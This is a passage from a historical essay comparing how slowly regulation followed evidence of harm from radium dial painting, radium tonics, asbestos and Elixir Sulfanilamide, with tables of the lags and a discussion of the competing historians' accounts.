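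Early that year, as complaints mounted, the company had asked Drinker to investigate. He visited in April with his wife Katherine Drinker and William Castle, both also of Harvard. Sharpe thinks the company asked them about zinc poisoning, not radium. The investigators found glowing dust on the painters' skin and underclothes, and abnormal blood in almost everyone. Their report of June 1924 identified radium as the probable cause and recommended precautions, including an end to lip-pointing. Arthur Roeder, the company's president, disputed the findings and refused to let them publish.

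The company then allegedly gave New Jersey's Department of Labor a falsified version of the report. The main evidence is an April 1925 letter from Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, who had learned that the department's copy said "every girl is in perfect condition". Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013) treats the alteration as fact. Sharpe and the Argonne history do not mention it and attribute the delay in publication to litigation. The two accounts are compatible, since the company had threatened to sue Drinker. The Drinkers sent the department the original and published it in August 1925, 14 months after delivering it to the company. "Why the lag varied" returns to concealment as a general cause of delay.

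By Harvard's account, the state's labour commissioner then ordered the company to adopt all of Drinker's precautions, and the factory closed as a result. The Argonne history says instead that it closed by 1926 because newspaper stories had made it hard to hire painters. In a 1928 letter to New York's health commissioner, the company's president claimed that managers had given "absolute instructions" against lip-pointing in 1924. He described hiring disabled people as an act of kindness that the public had turned against the company, and he did not mention Martland's research.

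### A disease slower than the law

New Jersey's compensation law covered accidents and a short list of named diseases. Radium poisoning was not on the list, and it could not count as an accident because nobody could say which day it had happened. The state added radium poisoning to the list in 1926, but only for workers who became disabled within five months of their last exposure, a deadline Fryer would have missed by more than a year. The change also did not apply to earlier cases.

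A worker could instead sue for negligence, but only within two years. In May 1927 the lawyer Raymond Berry sued for Fryer and four other former painters, asking for $250,000 each. He argued that the two years should run from the day the women learned what was wrong with them, because the company had misled them. The company replied that they had sued too late.

US Radium also disputed that the women were radioactive. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had worked for both the Bureau of Standards and US Radium, had tested their breath in November 1927. Each woman breathed for five minutes through bottles that removed moisture and dust, and the gold leaf in an electroscope then drifted at least twice as fast as normal, a sign of radioactivity. In April 1928 the company had the women examined by Flinn, Schlundt and its chief physicist, who reported no radium. Flinn had held the electroscope two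 to three feet away, with a table partly screening the women. At three feet, twice the distance Martland had used, he would have picked up only about a quarter as much radiation as Martland did. Hughes then had the women breathe onto screens coated with zinc sulphide, and saw flashes from all five. In November even the company's test, this time with an outside physicist present, found that all five were radioactive.

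In April 1928 the court adjourned the dial painters' case against US Radium until September because the company's experts would be abroad for the summer. Walter Lippmann, an editor at the *New York World* and a friend of Hamilton's, attacked the delay in print as a "damnable travesty of justice". The company first offered the women $10,000 each, with legal and medical costs deducted, and they refused (Cowen, *New Jersey's 'Radium Girls' and the NIST-Trained Scientist*). On 4 June 1928 they settled for $10,000 each, $600 a year, and their medical and legal costs. US Radium did not admit liability, and the settlement set no precedent. In 1936 a federal court held that another painter had sued too late, even though she had not known that radium was dangerous.

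The Consumers' League, which campaigned for better conditions for working women, did more to turn the deaths into a national issue. It got involved because Lenore Young, a health officer, had documented five suspicious cases and thought the authorities were hesitating. According to a Marxists Internet Archive review of Claudia Clark's book on the dial painters, Young feared losing the company's cooperation in other inquiries. The League recruited Hoffman, worked with Hamilton and, after the settlement, helped persuade the Surgeon General to hold a national conference in December 1928.

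The conference set up committees, but progress was slow. In 1929 federal labour investigators who had visited 31 plants reported 23 deaths and 19 living victims, and suggested prohibiting radium dials. The Public Health Service examined workers in 1929 and 1930 but did not publish its 28 recommendations until 1933. The Service found up to 11.3 micrograms of radium in people who had started before 1927. Those who started later, when employers were discouraging lip-pointing, had up to 3.5 micrograms, so they were still taking in radium but apparently much less of it.

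### Radithor and Eben Byers

Companies also sold radium as a drink. William Bailey, a businessman with no medical training, sold the best-known brand, Radithor, from about 1925 for a dollar a bottle. According to ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, a page from a museum of radiation history, customers bought more than 400,000 bottles. Each contained at least two microcuries of radium, half of it mesothorium, a shorter-lived form that US Radium also used in paint. (For ordinary radium, one microcurie is the activity of one microgram.) According to the Federal Trade Commission's later complaint against him, Bailey bought the concentrate from US Radium and added distilled water, though ORAU names a different supplier. His booklet recommended radioactive water for well over a hundred conditions, including anaemia and necrosis, both of which Martland had found in the dial painters.

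Eben Byers, a wealthy Pittsburgh industrialist and former national amateur golf champion, started drinking Radithor in 1927 on his doctor's prescription after hurting his arm. ORAU puts his intake at three bottles a day for two years. Researchers who measured the radium in his remains in 1965 estimated that he had swallowed about 5,000 microcuries, or 2,500 bottles, which roughly matches ORAU's figure. Time's April 1932 article *Radium Drinks* dates his first jaw pains to about 18 months earlier. A specialist who had seen some of the dial painters recognised the symptoms. Byers died on 31 March 1932, and newspapers covered his death heavily.

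It is tempting to conclude that the government acted against radium medicines because they had killed a rich man. The dates mostly count against this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1930 | The Trade Commission files its complaint against Bailey |
| About autumn 1930 | Byers's jaw pains begin |
| September 1931 | A Commission lawyer interviews Byers; Bailey then stops contesting the case |
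| December 1931 | The Commission issues its order |
| March 1932 | Byers dies |

The Commission began its case before Byers was visibly ill, so his standing did not start the action, though it probably helped at the end. His interview may have hastened the end of the case, since Bailey gave up his defence in the same month, and ORAU links the two events. His death also seems to have had an effect, as newspapers reported that officials were speeding up their inquiries into radium cures, and the American Medical Association withdrew its approval of internal radium medicines in 1932.

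About 14 months passed between Byers's first pains and the order, compared with six years between the first documented injury to a dial painter and the national conference. Much of this difference can be explained without Byers's wealth. By 1930 doctors already knew from the dial painters what swallowed radium did. The Commission could also act against false advertising without proving injury, whereas New Jersey's health officials, as Sharpe points out, had no legal responsibility for a hazard like this one. The Commission prohibited only Bailey's false claims, including the claim that alpha rays were harmless, and not the sale of radium water. In the early 1930s Bailey ran three more companies that sold radioactive products.

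### The limit of 2 May 1941

Britain's protection committee of 1921 and the international one of 1928 covered radium as well as X-rays, but a limit on radiation from outside the body did little to protect someone with radium in her bones. The dial painters needed a limit on the amount inside the body, and for years nobody could measure small amounts reliably. In the federal survey of 1929–30, the gamma-ray test had a typical error of 0.3 micrograms and gave readings of up to 0.8 micrograms for people who had never worked with radium. An inspector could not have used that test to enforce a limit of 0.1 micrograms.

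Robley Evans, a physicist who moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1934, solved most of this problem. Radon formed in the body either escapes in the breath or decays inside, where its products give off gamma rays. Evans measured both parts and added them. To measure the gamma rays, he replaced the electroscope with a far more sensitive tube counter and had the patient lie in an arc so that the whole body was about a metre from the counter. He published the method in 1937 and by 1940 had reliable measurements for 27 people, most of whom had carried radium for many years.

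Military demand then made a standard urgent. As the United States prepared for war, it needed luminous dials for aircraft, ships and gun sights, and factories were hiring. Among the dial workers whom Argonne researchers later identified but never measured, 35 had started between 1935 and 1939, and 804 between 1940 and 1944. The Navy pressed the National Bureau of Standards to take charge. The Bureau convened nine men, including a Navy captain, representatives of US Radium and another radium company, and Evans, Martland and Flinn. Their handbook, *Safe Handling of Radioactive Luminous Compound* (Handbook H27), appeared on 2 May 1941.

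The committee based its limit on Evans's 27 cases. Seven people had 0.5 microcuries or less in their bodies and no symptoms. The other 20 had 1.2 to 23 microcuries, and all had symptoms. The committee chose 0.1 microcuries, a fifth of the highest amount that seemed harmless. Its members had asked themselves what level they would accept for their own wives and daughters, but they left this test out of the handbook.

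The limit was more cautious than its basis in only seven healthy people suggests. The people in Evans's group had already lost most of their radium. By the formula above, someone with 0.5 microcuries left after 20 years had originally absorbed about 95 microcuries. The committee meant its limit to apply at all times, so a worker would have to stop long before absorbing that much. The Argonne history estimates the resulting safety margin at a factor of 10 to 100.

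The handbook also made the limit practical to check by giving its equivalent in exhaled radon, which was about one million-millionth of a curie per litre of air for a worker with 0.1 micrograms of radium in her body. Anyone at or above that level was to change jobs at once. The committee prohibited lip-pointing and suggested making the paint taste unpleasant. All of this was advice, and the Bureau could not penalise a factory that ignored it.

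The table shows the American lags in calendar years, counted from three starting points. The 1922 column starts from the year Maggia died, which was also the year of the first documented injury to a dial painter.

| Norm | Year | From first burns (1901) | From first death and documented dial-painting injury (1922) | From Martland's paper (1925) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Radium forbids lip-pointing, by its own account (company rule) | 1924 | 23 | 2 | Earlier |
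| New Jersey orders precautions at one factory (binding rule) | 1925 | 24 | 3 | Same year |
| New Jersey makes radium poisoning compensable (binding rule on payment) | 1926 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Public Health Service recommendations (official advice) | 1933 | 32 | 11 | 8 |
| Body limit of 0.1 microcuries (measurable standard) | 1941 | 40 | 19 | 16 |

The 40 years between the burns of 1901 and the 1941 standard exaggerate the delay for dial painters, because the burns gave little reason to expect bone disease from swallowed paint. The 16 years between Martland's paper and the standard are harder to excuse. The need for better instruments explains much of the delay until 1937, although a looser limit would have been possible earlier, and in 1936 a German researcher suggested limits of one or ten micrograms. The war probably explains why the standard came in 1941 and not later, since the evidence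 was ready but no one had turned it into a rule.

Ending lip-pointing protected the painters more than the limit did. The company's date of 1924 is doubtful as a record of workroom practice. In 1925 an Illinois firm told a federal investigator that the habit was practically impossible to stop, and *Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues) dates its effective end to about 1930. Even so, by 1994 Argonne researchers had found no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the industry after 1925. A simple instruction about brushes, without a numerical limit, had removed most of the danger some 15 years before the standard. The standard then helped keep intakes low when the war brought in hundreds of new painters.

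## Asbestos: an early rule that did not end the harm

Britain had a binding rule on asbestos dust by 1931, 30 years before it had one for radiation work. In the mid-1990s asbestos was still killing about 3,000 people a year there, and the number was rising. The 1931 rule left out many of the workers most at risk, and inspectors almost never prosecuted anyone under it. Its drafters also had only one disease in mind, but asbestos causes at least three.

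Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid but are flexible enough to spin and weave. Mining of chrysotile, or white asbestos, began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products. The fibres split lengthwise into ever finer ones, which people breathe in. They can cause asbestosis, in which scar tissue spreads between the air cells of the lungs until the person can barely breathe. Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year.

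### Warnings from 1898 to 1928

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, wrote in 1898 that asbestos dust had attracted her attention by its "evil effects". Under a microscope, the particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. The inspectors' report for that year also mentioned injuries to the lungs and bronchial tubes that doctors had attributed to the sufferers' work. Gee and Greenberg quote the report's sentence about these injuries as Deane's, but Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, credits it to her superior, Adelaide Anderson. He also points out that it referred to four dusty trades together, so it is unclear how many of the injured, if any, had worked with asbestos.

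The first identifiable patient came a year later, in 1899, when Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man had spent ten of those years in a carding room, where machines comb out the fibres. He said that ten people had been working there when he arrived and that the others had all died at around 30. He died in 1900, and a post-mortem confirmed severe scarring of the lungs without tuberculosis. The lags below are counted from 1898, but counting from 1899 would hardly change them.

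Murray described the case to a government committee on industrial diseases in 1906, but added that factories were now said to take considerable trouble over dust. The committee did not add asbestos disease to the list of diseases that qualified for compensation, and nobody checked whether the nine other workers had died. That year, a French factory inspector, Auribault, reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and described equipment that could capture the dust. The French authorities largely ignored the report.

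British officials investigated asbestos again, but not thoroughly. *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971) describes a Home Office survey of 1910–11 that covered 40 workers and found no serious hazard. In 1912 a Sheffield professor working for the Home Office showed that asbestos dust mildly scarred animals' lungs. Another inquiry in 1917 found no further evidence against asbestos, and the Home Office never published the results.

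Insurers acted sooner. In 1918, Frederick Hoffman, the statistician who later counted cases among the dial painters, reported that American and Canadian companies were declining to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was harmful. An insurer could act on suspicion because turning away a customer cost it little, while a government seeking to regulate factories would have had to justify the expense to their owners.

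Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers in Rochdale, Lancashire, died in 1924. Her doctor had diagnosed "asbestos poisoning" two years earlier and said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. At the inquest, the pathologist William Cooke testified that asbestos particles were, beyond reasonable doubt, the primary cause of death. But Kershaw also had tuberculosis, a common disease that also scars the lungs, so her case did not prove that asbestos was the cause. In February 1928, Glasgow's medical officer reported an asbestos worker with badly scarred lungs and no tuberculosis. The factory inspectors opened an inquiry the next month.

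### What the 1930 survey found

Edward Merewether, a doctor who had joined the factory inspectorate in 1927, carried out the medical half of the inquiry, and the engineer Charles Price studied ways of removing the dust. In *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, Merewether and Price (1930) estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked daily with pure or nearly pure asbestos. Merewether examined 374 of them and took chest X-rays of 133. He then excluded 11 people whose lungs might have been damaged by earlier jobs such as quarrying or coal mining. Among the remaining 363 people, 95 had asbestosis and another 21 had possible early signs.

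| Years in the industry | Share of workforce | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 62% | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 26% | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 7% | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 3% | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 2% | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 100% | 363 | 95 | 26% |

Gee and Greenberg give the rate among the longest-serving workers as 66%, but the original figures are 17 out of 21, or 81%. *Protecting the Workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998) and the epidemiologist David Ozonoff also put it at four in five.

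The survey had two biases that worked in opposite directions. In one, Merewether deliberately chose many long-serving workers, because there were so few of them and he wanted to know what had happened to their lungs, so the overall rate of 26% was too high for the industry. Merewether and Price corrected for this by applying each row's rate to that row's share of the workforce, and arrived at a little under one in eight.

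The second bias made the rates too low and could not be corrected. All but one of the people Merewether examined were at work that day, so he missed those who had become too ill to continue. He heard of several former asbestos workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints. The 81% is therefore the rate among people who were still fit enough to work after 20 years.

Merewether also found that in the dustier jobs, such as carding and weaving, 31 of 92 workers had asbestosis after five to nine years. Among spinners, who breathed less dust, the rate did not become high until about the fifteenth year. He concluded that reducing the dust would first delay the disease and then almost eliminate it, and expected a great improvement within about ten years.

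### The regulations of 1931

The inspectorate now moved quickly. Its deputy chief, Duncan Wilson, consulted the chairman of Turner Brothers before meeting the other asbestos textile firms in July 1930. Two inspectors and three company representatives spent the next six months working out which machines needed exhaust ventilation to remove the dust. The Trades Union Congress saw the proposals only in April 1931, after the manufacturers had approved them. It obtained overalls and dust-proof sacks for the workers, but Wilson rejected compulsory ventilation for ship refitting as impractical. Bartrip observes that negotiating with employers was normal, since the law gave them a right to object and allowed only "reasonably practicable" measures.

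The committee of inspectors and manufacturers also had to decide how much dust was acceptable. It took as its "dust datum" the conditions in one kind of spinning, done without exhaust ventilation in an otherwise good workroom, and called for controls only where there was more dust than that. This was risky because spinners had also developed asbestosis, though more slowly. Merewether had advised keeping dust below the level those spinners had breathed.

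The datum also had no numerical value, and Britain did not adopt a numerical limit until 1969. The inspectors could probably have tried a rough one, because the 1930 report included about 50 dust measurements, which showed nearly twice as much dust around dry cloth weaving as around spinning.

The Asbestos Industry Regulations, dated 31 December 1931, were the first of their kind in the world. They took effect in stages from March 1932 and applied to factories and workshops. They did not apply to jobs with only occasional exposure or to work on board ships, where contractors insulated boilers and pipes. Merewether and Price had listed insulation among the most important uses of asbestos outside manufacturing, but limited their medical survey to factory workers.

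By 1968 inspectors had brought just two prosecutions. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, later examined enforcement at a Yorkshire asbestos factory and strongly criticised the inspectors. That criticism is better evidence of weak enforcement than the number of prosecutions, because a low number could also mean that firms were obeying the rules. Bartrip quotes a 1942 letter to the chairman of Turner Brothers' parent company in which Merewether praised the industry's efforts.

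### Regular check-ups that missed the disease

The government also introduced compensation for asbestosis and regular medical examinations. Boards of doctors could suspend a sick worker. The scheme covered only certain "scheduled" processes, which at Turner Brothers in Rochdale employed about 500 people, half the workforce. It excluded laggers, who insulated pipes and boilers, and anyone who had left the industry before May 1931. Workers who were covered had to claim within three years of leaving, although the disease could take much longer to appear.

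Tweedale and Hansen found that the boards carried out 10,142 routine examinations between 1932 and 1940 and took an X-ray at about one in ten. In the same period, the boards suspended 139 workers for asbestosis, including some who had applied to the boards themselves. Official figures for 1931–40 show 148 deaths from the disease. James Grindrod, a 40-year-old weaver, received a "no action" certificate in 1933 and died the same year of pneumonia and asbestosis. Lily Taylor, who had worked in carding and spinning for 30 years, had 11 examinations that all ended in "no action". She retired ill in 1949 and died in 1957 of heart failure and asbestosis.

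Some of these failures were honest mistakes, since early asbestosis is easy to confuse with bronchitis or tuberculosis. The boards were also reluctant to put people out of work during the Depression, and many workers wanted to keep their wages. Tweedale and Hansen concede that suspending people earlier might not have saved many lives, because the damage was done by the time a doctor could diagnose asbestosis. But the low number of suspensions made the factories look safer than they were.

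The manufacturers worked to keep the scheme small. In 1932 Merewether found that packers and warehouse staff were also at risk and recommended including them. Turner & Newall, which owned Turner Brothers, suggested that the firms meet before seeing the Home Office, "to arrange an organised line of resistance". The officials dropped Merewether's proposal. That December one of the group's directors wrote of "stretching the regulations to suit our own ends".

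These letters became public because Chase Manhattan Bank sued Turner & Newall over the cost of removing asbestos from its New York skyscraper. The bank lost in 1995, but by then its lawyers had microfilmed about a million company documents. Up to 1948, the company paid about £73,000 for medical examinations and compensation, roughly 0.5 per cent of its after-tax profits in that period.

### Lung cancer and mesothelioma

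Doctors began reporting lung cancer in people with asbestosis in the 1930s. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, German researchers thought in 1938 that about 12% of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and in 1943 Germany made workers with both diseases eligible for compensation. In Britain, Turner & Newall workers with asbestosis had been dying of lung cancer since at least 1932. Post-mortem examinations found lung cancer in at least 18 Turner Brothers employees over the next two decades, but the company did not accept liability in any of the early cases.

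In 1953 Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. Doll followed 113 men who had each spent at least 20 years in jobs with asbestos exposure. Thirty-nine died, compared with the 15.4 expected from national death rates. Eleven died of lung cancer, when fewer than one such death was expected, and all 11 also had asbestosis. The directors tried to talk Doll out of publishing and then tried to stop the journal from printing the paper, which appeared in 1955.

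Britain did not compensate people for asbestos-related lung cancer until 1985, and then only if they also had asbestosis. Smoking explains part of this delay. A later study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than 50. When a smoker who had worked with asbestos developed lung cancer, it was therefore easy to blame the cigarettes, even though the asbestos had greatly increased the risk.

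Mesothelioma was easier to link to asbestos because it was so rare. In the mid-1950s C. A. Sleggs, a doctor in South Africa's asbestos-mining area, noticed several of these tumours and sent samples to the pathologist J. C. Wagner. They asked patients' relatives and colleagues about past contact with asbestos. Wagner (1960) called the resulting paper preliminary, but Gee and Greenberg report that 45 of the 47 patients had been exposed, many of them outside any workplace, including some who had played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. Monitoring factory workers for scarred lungs could not protect these people.

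In the United States, Irving Selikoff noticed that 15 of 17 patients from one asbestos plant had asbestos diseases. The company refused him access to its records, so he used trade union files to find insulation workers. Of the 392 with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 (86%) had asbestosis. Their lung cancer rate was seven times normal, and several had mesothelioma. Selikoff published this in 1964, more than 30 years after Britain had left most insulation work out of its regulations. The asbestosis rate was slightly higher than Merewether had found among the longest-serving factory workers in 1928–29, though the two surveys may have diagnosed it differently.

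In effect, the clock restarted with each disease:

| Disease | Early report | Main published evidence | Compensable in Britain | Years from main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1899 | 1924 (Cooke) | 1931 | 7 |
| Lung cancer | 1932 | 1955 (Doll) | 1985 | 30 |
| Mesothelioma | 1940s | 1960 (Wagner) | 1966 | 6 |

Protection from the dust lagged behind this evidence. New British regulations in 1969 set the first numerical limit, 2 million fibres per cubic metre of air, but it did not account for either cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later estimated that one in ten workers exposed at that level would develop asbestosis.

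### Why cleaner factories looked safe

In 1955 Doll thought the 1931 regulations had made the industry much safer, and another group of researchers hoped that cancer among asbestos workers might disappear. Asbestos diseases take so long to appear that this optimism was almost impossible to check.

*Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers* (Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman) recorded 2,271 deaths among 17,800 North American workers between 1967 and 1976. There was little extra cancer or asbestosis until 15 to 19 years after workers had started the job. Lung cancer peaked after 30 to 35 years, deaths from asbestosis after 40 to 45, and mesothelioma later still.

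Suppose that a factory with the same latencies installs fans in 1933, and that the fans do nothing whatever to protect health:

| Year | Workers hired in 1913 | Workers hired in 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 20 years after starting: disease is appearing | Just starting |
| 1945 | 32 years: lung cancer is near its peak | 12 years: little or no extra disease |
| 1955 | 42 years: asbestosis deaths are near their peak | 22 years: disease is appearing |
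| 1965 | 52 years: mesothelioma continues among survivors | 32 years: lung cancer is near its peak |
| 1975 | Few are still alive | 42 years: asbestosis deaths are near their peak |

In 1945 the manager could truthfully say that everyone who was ill had worked in the old dust, and that nobody hired since 1933 had fallen ill. Both statements would be true whether or not the fans fully protected the new workers. Nobody could tell which was the case until the 1950s, when the workers hired in 1933 would either start to fall ill or stay healthy. If the factory bought better fans in 1955, the manager could make the same claim about the new conditions, and nobody could test it until the 1970s.

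In Merewether's survey, 17 of the 21 longest-serving workers had asbestosis, but none of the 89 with under five years' service did. A doctor who examined only recent recruits in 1928 would therefore have found no asbestosis.

*Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes a US government study of four naval shipyards during the Second World War. The study found three cases of asbestosis among workers who insulated pipes. All three had probably breathed more dust than the recommended limit, so the researchers concluded that the work was safe below it. But the great majority of the workers had been exposed for less than five years.

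Doll's position in 1955 was better but still weak. He had found that disease was less common among workers who had spent less time in the pre-1933 conditions. But those who had worked only in the newer conditions had been exposed for at most 22 years, and lung cancer was only starting to appear by that point.

### When the British clock should start

Bartrip disagrees with Tweedale and Hansen about whether Britain was slow to act on asbestos, in articles published in the same issue of *Medical History*. Bartrip thinks the critics rely on hindsight. The early warnings were a few lines in very long reports, and one of Anderson's took up less than six lines of a 536-page volume. Leading textbooks on industrial disease hardly mentioned asbestos. Once strong medical evidence arrived in the 1920s, the inspectorate investigated and produced regulations in under four years. Thomas Legge, a former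 chief medical inspector who had resigned over the government's failure to ban lead paint, praised the inspectorate's speed.

Gee and Greenberg reply, in effect, that the evidence was weak before the 1920s because nobody had looked for it. Deane had explained in 1898 that proof would require comparing death rates, since a few long-serving workers in any unhealthy trade survive and seem healthy. Officials could have made that comparison, or at least traced the nine colleagues of Murray's patient. Legge himself later wrote that opportunities to discover and prevent the disease "were badly missed", though Bartrip reads this as natural regret in hindsight.

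The choice of starting date matters much more for the first rule than for the later ones:

| Norm in Britain | Year | Years from first warning (1898) | Years from Glasgow case (1928) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust regulations (binding rule) | 1931 | 33 | 3 |
| Fibre limit (measurable standard) | 1969 | 71 | 41 |
| Ban on all asbestos | 1998 | 100 | 70 |

Bartrip is persuasive about the years from 1928 to 1931 but less so about the years before, because the Home Office's main survey covered only 40 people. At the rate Merewether later found, about five of them would have had asbestosis. The true number was probably smaller because the industry was younger in 1910, so the survey could easily have missed the problem.

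The critics have the better case about what happened after 1931. Bartrip notes that inspectors recorded twice as many asbestosis deaths in 1957 as in 1931, while asbestos imports had grown more than sevenfold, and concludes that the industry had become safer for its size. But people who died in 1957 had mostly started work decades earlier, when imports were far lower, so dividing their deaths by 1957 tonnage makes the improvement look larger than it was. Tweedale and Hansen report that new cases rose from 20 or 30 a year in the 1950s to over 100 a year by the late 1960s. Some of that rise may reflect better diagnosis, but Merewether had predicted that the disease would almost disappear.

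The company records show that the largest firm resisted extending the medical scheme, tried to suppress Doll's results and fought compensation claims. They do not show that manufacturers deliberately delayed the 1931 regulations, and Bartrip found the manufacturers cooperative. This evidence comes mainly from one company, but it was the industry leader in Britain.

### From limits to bans

Television and pressure from victims' families helped bring about tighter rules. In 1982 Yorkshire Television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos factory. Doll called the programme unscientific and emotional, but the government responded to it by carrying out recommendations an official inquiry had made in 1979. By 1984 it had introduced licensing and cut the limit for white asbestos to a quarter of the 1969 figure.

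By then a ban was also practical. Legge had accepted regulation in 1931 partly because he believed there was no suitable substitute for asbestos. But many American oil refineries used mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s there were substitutes for most uses of asbestos. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease expected between 1969 and 2030.

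France banned asbestos in 1997. Britain, which had relied on controls on its use since 1931, adopted a ban in 1998. The European Union followed in 1999 and gave its members until 2005 to comply. Canada, a major producer, complained to the World Trade Organization that the French ban was an unfair barrier to trade and that countries could use asbestos safely under such controls. The organisation rejected the complaint in 2000 and Canada's appeal in 2001, finding that nobody had shown the controls to be effective.

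The United States took longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a ban in 1989, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck it down in 1991. In March 2024, the agency issued a new rule banning the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, which include brake parts, gaskets and equipment for making chlorine (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). The rule allows years for some of these uses to be phased out. It came 106 years after Hoffman reported that insurers were turning asbestos workers away.

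The EPA began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the effort that July. Chemical industry associations argued in court that the ban went too far, while a union and several health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (Engelhardt, 2026), holding that none of the challengers had properly shown a concrete injury that entitled them to sue. Firefighters had cited data showing that they develop mesothelioma at twice the normal rate, but the court considered their claim of increased risk too speculative. Because mesothelioma takes decades to appear, this test is hard to meet.

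The ban therefore stands, but the judges did not decide whether the EPA had been right to impose it. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that another panel of the same court had struck down the agency's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, in September, so similar rules are not secure. The asbestos ban also does not cover other types of fibre or the asbestos already in American buildings. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after exposure, so someone who breathes in dust from that asbestos during a renovation in 2026 could develop the disease in the 2060s.

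## Comparison cases: sulfanilamide, thalidomide, vinyl chloride and white phosphorus

British asbestos workers got a numerical dust limit 71 years after the first warning, and X-ray workers got a tolerance dose 38 years after the first documented injury. Other hazards led to rules much faster, or appeared to. In 1938 the United States passed a new drug law less than nine months after doctors reported deaths from a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Laws also followed soon after doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects and vinyl chloride to a rare liver cancer, though both substances had injured people earlier. With white phosphorus matches, doctors knew the cause of the injuries almost from the start, yet Finland and the United States acted 40 years apart.

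### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide worked well against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers wanted it as a liquid. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) describes how the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The company began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide in early September.

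On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that the elixir had killed several patients. The association's laboratory identified the solvent, and warnings went out at once through newspapers and radio. Victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks before they died of kidney failure. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* puts the deaths at 73 or more, perhaps over 90, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* gives a later count of 105.

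The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the 1906 drug law, sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the rest. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. But the law did not prohibit selling untested or even poisonous medicines. The FDA could seize the product only because its label was false, since "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the inspectors would have had no authority to take it.

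The bill that became the 1938 law was already four years old when these deaths happened. Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft it and admitted he was biased, called its history a campaign of attrition. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on 12 June 1933. Food and drug companies opposed it, and most newspapers ignored it, in Cavers's view because it threatened their advertising income. The Senate passed a weakened version in 1935. The House passed its own version in June 1936, but the bill died the next day, when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA regulate health-related advertising. The Senate tried again in March 1937, and the House had still not acted when the elixir went on sale.

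The deaths changed what the bill contained. Until then, it would mainly have helped the FDA police drugs already on sale. Inspectors could have seized the elixir because it was dangerous rather than because of its name, but Cavers thought the poisonings might well have happened anyway. He also believed that Congress would never have accepted a full licensing system. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill that required companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. Congress put a similar provision into the main bill, and President Roosevelt signed that bill on 25 June. The binding rule therefore came eight and a half months after the first documented injury.

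How much public anger contributed is less clear. According to the FDA's history of the law, a public outcry pushed the whole bill through Congress. But Cavers, writing five months after it passed, suspected that few Americans had heard of it, and consumer groups were still asking the FDA what had become of the bill. Both accounts may be partly right, since the deaths made news even if the bill did not, and both houses of Congress demanded a report on them. Opposition continued, however. Early in 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as many in the industry wanted, and apple growers kept fighting for easier ways to challenge the FDA's rules in court.

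According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly hold that new regulation follows tragedies. Drug tragedies before Elixir Sulfanilamide had not led to new regulation. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, pointed out in 1937 that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had killed or blinded many people and was still doing so. He also mentioned radium medicines, one of which had killed Eben Byers in 1932, six years before the 1938 law. Unlike these drugs, the elixir killed about 100 people within weeks, all with the same symptoms and all after taking one company's product.

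The law did not protect patients in other countries. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* links the deaths of more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia in 2022 to cough syrups containing diethylene glycol and a related solvent.

### Thalidomide

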